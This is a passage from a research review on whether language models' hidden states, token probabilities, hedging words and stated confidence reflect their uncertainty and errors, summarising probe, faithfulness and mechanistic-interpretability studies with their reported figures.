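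The direction's lead was largest on TruthfulQA, at 38 to 52 points. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks, because the direction that worked there was fitted on fifty labelled TruthfulQA questions, and one fitted on school science questions did not transfer. The successful direction may reflect whatever the benchmark's true answers have in common, such as a debunking tone, while token probability was higher for the popular misconception.

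Li and colleagues, whose small average gains came up earlier, built the most demanding output baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they combined the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and a set of statistics on token probabilities and agreement between samples. They trained one classifier on all of this and another that also received a score from the hidden states. One task asked the model for the catalogue identifier of a hacking technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice cybersecurity test. The AUROC figures for detecting errors were:

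| Task and model | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. On the identifier task, a probe with an AUROC of 0.94 would have looked excellent on its own, but it did worse than the outputs and added almost nothing to them because they left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the identifiers in the answer alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983, perhaps because the same invented identifier could appear in both the training and the test data.

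Llama's gain on multiple choice fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 when the baseline included the model's full response. Llama tends to explain its choice, while Qwen usually returns only a letter, so some of the information that seemed to be only in Llama's hidden states was in its explanation. These are conservative estimates of how much hidden states add to token probabilities, because the baseline includes much more information than the probabilities. The estimates all come from a single subject area.

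Output probabilities also predict some other targets nearly as well as hidden states do. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote physics problems in sets of four that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. On half of the sets, changing the detail cut the probability Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave to the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. A probe on the prompt's hidden states predicted which sets would have this effect with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier using only the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached 0.727, and the difference was not statistically significant.

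### What remains after controlling for confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, made the comparison across more models but used a probe that predicts a different target, per-token loss. This loss measures how little probability a model gave to the next word in a text, usually a Wikipedia article. A high loss doesn't mean the model asserted something false, so the results bear only indirectly on factual errors.

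In GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514. When Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the hidden state, the correlation fell to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, these controls removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's signal, with a range from 43.8% to 75.8%. The probability of the top choice captures only part of the information in the output. When Carmichael also controlled for the entropy of the whole distribution in GPT-2, the correlation fell further, to 0.211. So on average, well over half of the probes' signal was confidence that anyone with access to the output probabilities could have read.

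The controlled correlation varied greatly between models. It was 0.313 in Mistral 7B and 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B, but only about 0.09 in Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, below the level Carmichael treats as detectable. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size, so neither can explain the difference between them. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the signal fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, even though the model's predictions kept improving. Whether a probe can find anything beyond the outputs therefore depends on the model, and a result from one family is a poor guide to another.

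According to the study, the remaining signal in practice catches about one in eight confident errors that confidence monitoring misses. Carmichael applied a probe trained on Wikipedia text to three question-answering tasks in three models, with the probe and a confidence monitor each flagging 20% of cases. In seven of the nine task-model combinations, the probe flagged between 10.9% and 13.4% of the errors that the confidence monitor missed.

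The one-in-eight figure should be compared with chance. A monitor that flags a random fifth of all cases also catches about a fifth of the errors that confidence misses. If confidence misses 65% of errors, the random monitor catches 13% of all errors this way. Carmichael calculated this baseline as 13.0% for GPT-2 on ordinary text, where the probe caught 14.9%. For Llama 3.2 3B, which had almost no signal left after the controls, the probe still caught 11.6% on ordinary text. Carmichael did not calculate a random baseline for the question-answering tasks, so the one-in-eight figure does not show that the probe beats chance on them. On the fluent falsehoods in TruthfulQA, the probe performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.57.

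### Hard questions and doubtful answers

Even after controlling for the output, a probe may have learned only which questions are hard. Hidden states added little beyond the question text for Qwen3-1.7B on Kazei's own benchmark, but this does not hold for every small model. Kazei also drew balanced samples of right and wrong answers from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of trivia questions, and compared the probe's accuracy with that of the best of four text-based classifiers. The probe led by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA for Llama 3.2 3B, and by 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

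Post-training is a more likely cause of the difference between the models than size or refusal rate. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers included a stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama also refuses far more often, and a probe could score well by predicting refusals, but its leads were still 20.8 and 17.7 points with refusals removed.

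Llama 3.2 3B has the strongest hidden-state signal in Kazei's study and almost none in Carmichael's. The results can both be right, because Kazei compared hidden states with the question text and Carmichael compared them with the output. If post-training made Llama spread its probability over many answers when it lacks a fact, its hidden states would predict much better than the question text but add little to what the output already shows. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also predict different things. Scoring a probe against both baselines on the same answers could test it.

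Comparing two answers to the same question controls for difficulty more strictly. Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applied this comparison to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model worked through logic puzzles in writing, and the probe read hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding attempts that had already stated an answer. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, while token probability scored 0.515, barely above chance. This gap looks like strong evidence that the hidden states contain information that token probability misses.

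Most of that advantage disappeared in a second experiment with 1,164 new puzzles. The baseline here combined token probability with six facts about each puzzle, such as the length of its proof and which option was correct. This baseline reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

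Within the same puzzle, the probe still scored the correct attempt above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. Neither difficulty nor token probability can explain this, but the visible text can, since a simple word-count classifier given the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs. The probe mostly detected attempts that would quickly reach a wrong answer. It was right in 76% of pairs where the wrong attempt reached its answer first, but in only 52% of the rest, which is no better than guessing. On school maths problems, and in another version of the model, the within-question results were too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

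Results on programming tasks are similar. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared passing and failing programs written for the same problem. In DiffuCoder-7B, which writes code by repeatedly revising a partly masked draft, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 and token entropy reached 0.838, though this comparison covers only 19 problems. In Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe scored 0.677 and the probability of the program scored 0.703. The probe had no consistent lead, even though the team picked its best layer on the same data they report, which favours the probe.

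### Errors that look like correct recall

Some errors are hard to detect from either hidden states or output probabilities. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may answer Chicago because many texts mention him and that city together, although he was born in Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such errors differ inside the network from errors made in ignorance, such as inventing a birthplace for someone the model knows nothing about.

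Researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 factual prompts. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person or thing the question was about and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they concluded that the error depended on what the model associated with that subject and called it an associated hallucination. They called the other errors unassociated hallucinations. By this rule, 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

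Associated errors went through the network much as correct answers did. In Llama, information about the subject reached the final position just as strongly, and the final hidden states overlapped with those of correct answers. Unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, and their output probabilities were spread over many possible answers. The ability of different signals to separate each kind of error from correct answers, in AUROC, reflects this:

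| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The number of people who read the subject's Wikipedia page predicts unassociated errors nearly as well as token probability does, and the probe adds only a little to either. Much of what the probe detects in these cases could be how obscure the name is. The outputs reveal nothing about associated errors, so the hidden states reveal more, but the signal is weak (0.63 to 0.69). Some of it may come from the type of question, for example if questions about birthplaces produce more of these errors than questions about employers.

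Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama's errors on the least popular subjects, but close to 30% on the most popular ones, which people are more likely to ask about. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as its refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training it on associated errors raised the refusal rate for those questions only to 33%. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether the answer is true.

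Truthfulness probes often perform poorly on realistic material. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) retested earlier claims about these probes on two open models, using more plausible false statements and statements built from the models' own answers. The earlier findings held up only in part, and the probes had difficulty generalising to the model-generated statements.

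A model can also be certain of a wrong answer to a question it is able to answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in repeated attempts. They then asked the same questions after a short preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 9B and 27B, most of them with and without instruction tuning.

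One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, its lead over the second most likely token, and how much repeated answers varied in meaning. For each measure, the cutoff for certainty was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. Some of these were not very certain, since the cutoff for the base Mistral model was a probability of only 0.5. The instruction-tuned Mistral is a more convincing case, because about 20% of its wrong answers had a probability of 0.9 or more.

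These errors do not appear to be random. Simhi and colleagues tested two preambles and found that, for the base Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under either preamble did so under both, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors. Repeating the same prompt would reveal little doubt about such an answer, but rewording it might, because the study counted only errors on questions the model had answered correctly when asked plainly. *HACK* (2025) likewise treats certainty and knowledge as separate axes for classifying hallucinations.

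### Two gaps

Hidden states usually reveal only a little more than a strong output baseline, often a few hundredths of AUROC and sometimes nothing. An engineer who can read token probabilities therefore loses little by not having a probe. A chatbot user normally sees only the words of the answer, so whether those words reflect the output probabilities is a separate problem from how much hidden states add to them.

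Even if hidden states held no information beyond the output probabilities, the wording could still hide the model's uncertainty. In the example of the organist's birthday, the token probabilities would put 14 March at 0.4 and spread the rest over other dates. The program picks one date and adds it to the text without the probabilities, so the reader can't tell whether that date had a probability of 0.4 or 0.99.

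A model hedges only if it gives enough probability to hedging words. If openings such as "I'm not sure" have a combined probability of 0.01, about 99 answers in 100 will start as flat statements, however evenly the model spreads probability over possible dates. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number doesn't necessarily help, because it produces the number as text too. In Ferdous's test with glare on photographs, token probability separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did, without any use of hidden states. Carmichael also cites work by Ji and colleagues in which the uncertainty a model expressed in words correlated only moderately with how much its answers varied in meaning.

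Better wording can't help with errors like the one about Obama's birthplace, where the model gives the wrong answer a high probability. A model whose words matched its probabilities perfectly would still state such errors firmly, and only an outside check, such as a search, would probably catch them. In Cheang and colleagues' data, however, 84% of Llama 3 8B's errors were of the unassociated kind, for which token probability alone had an AUROC of 0.86. For most of those errors, the output probabilities already reflected uncertainty that a reader of the text could not see.

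## How far the wording departs from the model's own uncertainty

A model expresses its uncertainty faithfully when its wording sounds as certain as the model is. If its sampled answers about the organist's birthday agree 40% of the time, a faithful answer should leave a reader about 40% sure of the date. If the samples always agree, a faithful answer states the date without hedging. Faithfulness is the match between decisiveness (how certain the wording sounds) and intrinsic confidence (how consistently the samples agree), whether or not the answer is true.

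Faithfulness therefore differs from calibration. A model that always says, without hedging, that red enrages bulls is perfectly faithful but wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call such errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them.

A model's stated confidence can also be well calibrated but unfaithful to its own uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. On 50, its samples always agree and it is always right. On the other 50, its samples agree 20% of the time and it is right 10 times. If it adds "I'm about 60% sure" to every answer, its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, because 60 answers are correct. But each hedge is 40 points away from the model's own confidence, too low for the first 50 answers and too high for the rest.

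Yona and colleagues also argue that faithfulness is more achievable than avoiding errors by declining to answer. To decline only when it would be wrong, a model has to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which it can do only partly. In their simulation with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% this way meant losing 52% of the correct answers. To hedge faithfully, a model only needs to detect its own confidence and choose words to match, and all the information this requires is inside the network.

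### Scoring an answer

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned the idea into a score. They split a response into assertions, give each one a decisiveness and an intrinsic confidence between 0 and 1, and compute:

faithfulness = 1 − (1 / n) Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Here n is the number of assertions. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to the assertion, judging only from the response. Confidence is measured by asking the model the same question 20 more times and taking the share of new answers that don't contradict the assertion. A second language model rates the decisiveness and looks for contradictions.

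Suppose a model writes "He was German. He was born on 14 March." Of 20 new answers, 19 are consistent with the nationality and 8 with the date, so the confidences are 0.95 and 0.40. Suppose also that a flat statement has a decisiveness of 1 and that adding "I think" lowers it to 0.6. The score then depends on where the hedge goes:

| Where "I think" appears | Gap for nationality | Gap for birthday | Faithfulness |
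|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| Birthday only | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| Both sentences | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.725 |
| Nationality only | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.525 |

Averaging this score over a dataset would give a model that never hedges close to 1 on easy questions, even though it never adjusts its wording. Its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence, so its average is its mean confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5 on cMFG however easy the questions are, as long as every bin contains some answers.

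However, a model can score between 0.5 and 0.75 just by hedging more, regardless of which answers are doubtful. If it gave every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5, its average gap across the bins would be 0.25 and its cMFG would be 0.75, even though its guesses sounded as sure as its certainties. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence helps show whether the hedges are in the right places.

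### Results across models and prompts

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions from real users. When they asked for a succinct answer, none of the models hedged, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain helped most with Gemini Ultra on PopQA, raising cMFG to 0.70. The same instruction gave only 0.59 on Natural Questions, and adding worked examples to it lowered the PopQA score to 0.53. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, as the models hedged some high-confidence answers and stated some low-confidence ones flatly.

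*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense. The open models had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the closed ones were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. When the models weren't asked to express uncertainty, their average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best prompt for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, and the exact wording of the request made little difference. The correlation across datasets between average decisiveness and average confidence was statistically significant in only two of the 16 models.

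The team then tried what they call metacognitive prompts. These are system instructions that describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty, and the most effective version also lists examples of hedging phrases. They raised a model's average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no prompt and left accuracy about the same as a simple request to hedge did. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons. To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Liu and colleagues removed the description and kept the hedging phrases. On PopQA, the cMFG scores were:

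| Model | Simple request | Hedging phrases only | Description and phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The hedging phrases alone account for between half and four fifths of the gain over the simple request. The description without the phrases did about as well as the phrases alone, or slightly better, so either one seems to be enough for much of the effect. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, the score of a model that hedges every answer to the same moderate degree. The prompts may have made the models draw on their own uncertainty, but the scores are also consistent with the models simply hedging more.

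Methods that aim at ordinary calibration did not reliably raise cMFG. Temperature scaling had small and mixed effects, and a prompt that asks the model to recall facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence lowered cMFG to between 0.17 and 0.29 on the four models tested.

### Whether a hedge has a stable meaning

These scores depend on reading hedges as a person would, which may be unfair to a model that uses them differently. If a model wrote "perhaps" when, and only when, it was 90% confident, its users could learn what the word meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such consistent meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the sampled agreement of the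 sentences that contained it.

Within a dataset, this average was a fair guide to new sentences with the same hedge, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. Applying averages from one dataset to another raised the error to between 0.12 and 0.29. In most of the models, a hedge's average also rose and fell with accuracy, so the same word tended to accompany less certain answers on harder tasks.

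The model's average confidence was also similar from one hedge to another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, although confidence in individual answers generally ran from 0 to 1. Some of the mismatch came from too much hedging. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, the gap between how certain a hedge sounds to people and the model's confidence tended to be larger for hedges used with high confidence. A large gap at high confidence means that the hedge understates the model's confidence, so these models were hedging answers they would probably have given again.

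The order of the hedges, from least to most confident, looked more stable between datasets, with a correlation of at least 0.68 for most models, but this ranking counted the absence of any hedge as an entry. When Liu and Cohan removed that entry, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B, though it didn't change in Qwen3-1.7B. With most of these models, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence contains a hedge but not much from which hedge it is.

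They also tried a metacognitive prompt from *MetaFaith* on four models, and in all four the model's average confidence became more similar from one hedge to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of these averages fell from 29% of their mean to 13%. If the prompt had tied particular words more closely to the model's uncertainty, we would expect the averages to spread out. This makes it more likely that much of the improvement in cMFG came from hedging more often.

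### Long reasoning traces

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing whole responses is a poor way to measure their confidence, because two attempts rarely follow the same steps. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored each step separately in seven models and estimated confidence in three ways. The first used token probabilities. The second combined these probabilities with hidden states to carry doubt forward from earlier steps. For the third, sampled agreement, they restarted the model ten times from the same point in its reasoning and checked whether the next steps were consistent.

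They also changed cMFG, because its fixed bins can be empty or nearly empty when a model's confidence stays within a narrow range. Such bins may explain some strange results in *MetaFaith*, such as scores of 0.00 for both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini on one dataset. The new version averages only over the range of confidence that the model covers.

For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, average scores on the new measure were between 0.66 and 0.78. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier results, though they look better. A model whose confidence ranged evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 would score 0.75 without ever hedging. The correlations between decisiveness and confidence are more informative, but they depend heavily on how confidence is estimated. Over whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities and at only 0.10 with sampled agreement.

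Gani and colleagues then compared two instruction-tuned models with versions of the same models that had received further training on long reasoning traces. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the results with token probabilities were:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning-tuned | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
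| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning-tuned | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

After the reasoning training, the models questioned and corrected themselves much more, but their token probabilities stayed high. Gani and colleagues conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making that caution reflect their uncertainty. That may be right, but a model that has learned to write "wait, let me check" at certain points will give those words a high probability even if it is uncertain about the step before them. The comparison didn't measure agreement across repeated samples, so we can't tell from it whether the hesitation matched the models' uncertainty about the reasoning.

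Metacognitive prompts improved the reasoning models' accuracy but left their average faithfulness score almost unchanged on all three estimates.

### Stated numbers

Asking a model for a numerical confidence avoids having to judge how certain a sentence sounds. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models this way, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Most of the numbers were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, but its stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of only 0.63. When it reasoned step by step through school maths problems, it got 93.6% right, and its stated confidence was 100% for every answer. The ECE was therefore low, at 0.064, but the confidence figures couldn't help identify the mistakes because they were all the same. Agreement among samples was far more useful. On the same maths problems, GPT-3.5's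 stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, while agreement with five samples reached 0.93.

Those models are old, but the link between stated and intrinsic confidence was still weak in a much larger comparison. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the team compared the rating with the probability the model gave to that option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135. At that level, one measure accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

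Averages pooled across models can make stated confidence look more closely tied to token probability than it is. In one study, the correlation between mean stated confidence and mean token probability was 0.48 across all combinations of task, model and prompt. Much of that correlation arose because instruction-tuned models scored higher on both measures than base models, which have had only pretraining. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was practically zero.

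A paired comparison of base and instruction-tuned models gave these averages:

| Measure | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated confidence with token probability | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance between the two | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | below 0.001 |

Instruction tuning was associated with clearly worse calibration and a slightly larger gap between the model's reported confidence and its token probabilities. But the correlation between the two was no lower after tuning and was already weak in the base models, so these results don't suggest that tuning broke a strong link. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which compares paired models from three families, also reports that instruction tuning raised confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

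However, the two kinds of model received different prompts. The base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores, while the tuned models got written instructions about the format. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that the scores in such examples influence the scores a model gives. Ghosh and colleagues planned a similar comparison with Qwen2.5-7B but had to drop it because the base model used essentially only two of the five labels, those for "certain" and "no idea".

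Much of the variation between models was due to how widely their stated numbers were spread. Many smaller base models gave almost everything an 8 or a 10. A wider spread was associated with a higher correlation but also with a larger distance from the token probabilities, so a wider spread alone doesn't make the numbers accurate.

A model's stated confidence can be useful even when it is inaccurate. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence in that answer raised this to 78.3%.

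### What the measurements depend on

The judge of decisiveness is one source of error. Yona and colleagues found that their judge broadly agreed with a survey of how people interpret hedges. But when Liu and colleagues tested the same setup on 300 answers with added hedges, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their own setup. The main result from 2024 still holds, because the models didn't hedge and almost any judge would rate an unhedged statement close to 1. The small differences between hedging prompts are less reliable. People also disagree about what a hedge means, so *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents the confidence a phrase conveys as a distribution instead of a single number.

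Agreement among sampled answers is also an imperfect measure of the model's uncertainty. For *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues generated the extra answers with beam search, which looks for highly probable texts, so the answers may agree more than randomly drawn ones would. They also left other measures of confidence out of the main experiments because these matched decisiveness poorly in early trials. Leaving them out favours the models, so the mismatch could be larger than the published scores suggest.

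Stated numbers depend heavily on how one asks for them. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from certain to no idea
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

The numbers, labels and choices ranked the questions differently, though the rankings should be similar if all three reflected one underlying confidence. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and choices, and −0.07 between numbers and choices. The models also passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is really 90% confident should never pass.

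Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or unrelated text in front of the question, and all three raised stated confidence while weakening its correlation with token probability. Asking the models to report the probabilities in their final layer made no significant difference. Some of the weak correlation in the 30-model study may therefore come from its prompts, and testing a single prompt format can't show how much of its uncertainty a model can report.

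## How a model computes the confidence it states

A model's stated confidence follows token probability only loosely, so it must also depend on something else. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, which a Google DeepMind team presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traces where in the network this confidence comes from. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers.

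The team wanted to know when the model computes its confidence and what it bases the confidence on. Suppose a model has answered "14 March" to the question about the organist and is then asked how confident it is. It might compute a rating from the question and answer at that point, which the team calls just-in-time computation. Or it might have assessed the date as soon as it finished writing it and only retrieve the result when asked, which the team calls cached retrieval.

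Research on decisions in humans and animals offers two accounts of what confidence is based on. On a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also sets the confidence in it. In a language model that signal is token probability, so a model that gave 14 March a probability of 0.4 would report about 40%. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the finished answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compare this separation to the difference between recall and recognition, since someone may fail to recall a fact and still recognise that their answer is wrong. A first-order system can report low confidence, but it can't conclude that another answer would have been better, because it gives its chosen answer the highest rating.

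### Reading the state before the request

Gemma first answered questions from TriviaQA. For each question, the team then gave it a new prompt containing the question, Gemma's answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and finally "Confidence:". Gemma wrote its rating without any reasoning.

The line break is the important position because its hidden state can't reflect the instructions, which come later in the text. If changing that state changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant to its confidence before it processed the instructions. The team compared the line break with the next token, as a control, and with the final colon, where the model produces the rating.

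However, the prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given earlier. This line doesn't mention confidence, but it may suggest that the answer will be reviewed, and ordinary conversations don't include it. The experiments can therefore show that the model assesses its answer without an explicit request, which is slightly weaker than showing that it does so whenever it answers a question.

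### From the answer to the rating

The team began by steering Gemma's confidence ratings. They averaged the hidden states from 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain", subtracted the average for 25 answers it had rated "No chance", and added the difference to the hidden state at one position and layer. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. At the line break, steering moved the rating up or down as intended, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon it worked best at layers 30 to 35, and at the control token it had no effect. These results count against the idea that the model holds no confidence signal until someone asks for one.

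Steering changes the model's state artificially, so the team also used patching to test what the natural state does. For 200 high-confidence answers, they replaced the input at the answer tokens with an average taken from other trials. This erased the answer, and the rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original state at a single position. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control token, so the line break carries part of the information needed for the rating. Restoring the final colon at late layers recovered almost all of the lost confidence, as expected, because the model produces the rating directly from that position.

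To test whether the model needs the information at the line break, the team ablated it by replacing the state there with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly around layer 25, while ablating the control token had no effect. The model evidently uses the information at the line break but can also get it elsewhere.

The line break might still carry only the content of the answer, from which later layers compute the confidence rating. To test this, the team replaced the model's state at the line break with the state from a different question of similar length. If the state carried only content, any replacement should disrupt the rating about equally. Instead, the rating moved towards the confidence of the trial that supplied the new state, falling when a low-confidence state replaced a high-confidence one and rising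 in the opposite case. Swaps between trials of similar confidence did not produce these shifts.

The swap shows that the state carries information about confidence. As with probes, though, that information could be little more than how familiar the model is with the names in the question. Swapping states between two different answers to the same question would be a stricter test.

The team checked whether the interventions were disrupting the model in general by measuring how far each one moved the hidden state. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. At the line break, pairs of ordinary trials almost always scored 0.998 or higher. The stronger of the two main steering settings produced scores between 0.992 and 0.994, which are outside that range, although the team said the interventions stayed within it. But the same setting moved the control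 token's state about as far without changing the ratings, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

The last experiment traced the route between positions. Attention is the mechanism that lets one position take in information from earlier ones, and the team blocked it between chosen positions. With the full prompt, blocking the final colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in the control. But blocking it from reading the line break made no difference either. More than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the two, and the information probably travels through them. The team therefore wrote a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The main results were:

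| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon reading the line break | about 21% |
| Short | Line break reading the answer | about 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading the line break | 20% |
| Full | All later tokens reading the answer | 70% |
| Full | All later tokens except the line break reading the answer | 40% |

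In the short prompt, blocking attention from the line break to the answer had the largest effect at layers 22 to 28, and blocking attention from the colon to the line break had the largest effect at layers 30 to 36. This order suggests that information from the answer tokens passes first to the line break and then to the final colon. The model doesn't seem to compute the rating at the colon directly from the question and answer.

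With the full prompt, 40% of ratings still changed when only the line break could read the answer, so other tokens after the answer must normally read it too. Those tokens all belong to the request for a rating, so some of the assessment may happen after the request has begun, in the instructions rather than at the final colon. The team describes cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. Their results clearly show that it contributes, but "dominant" is harder to justify because blocking the direct route raises the share of ratings that change by only about 11 percentage points over the control.

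### What the stored state adds to token probability

To decide between the first-order and second-order accounts, the team measured how well token probabilities predict stated confidence. They used six summaries of the probabilities in each answer, including the mean, the lowest value and the value for the first token. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%.

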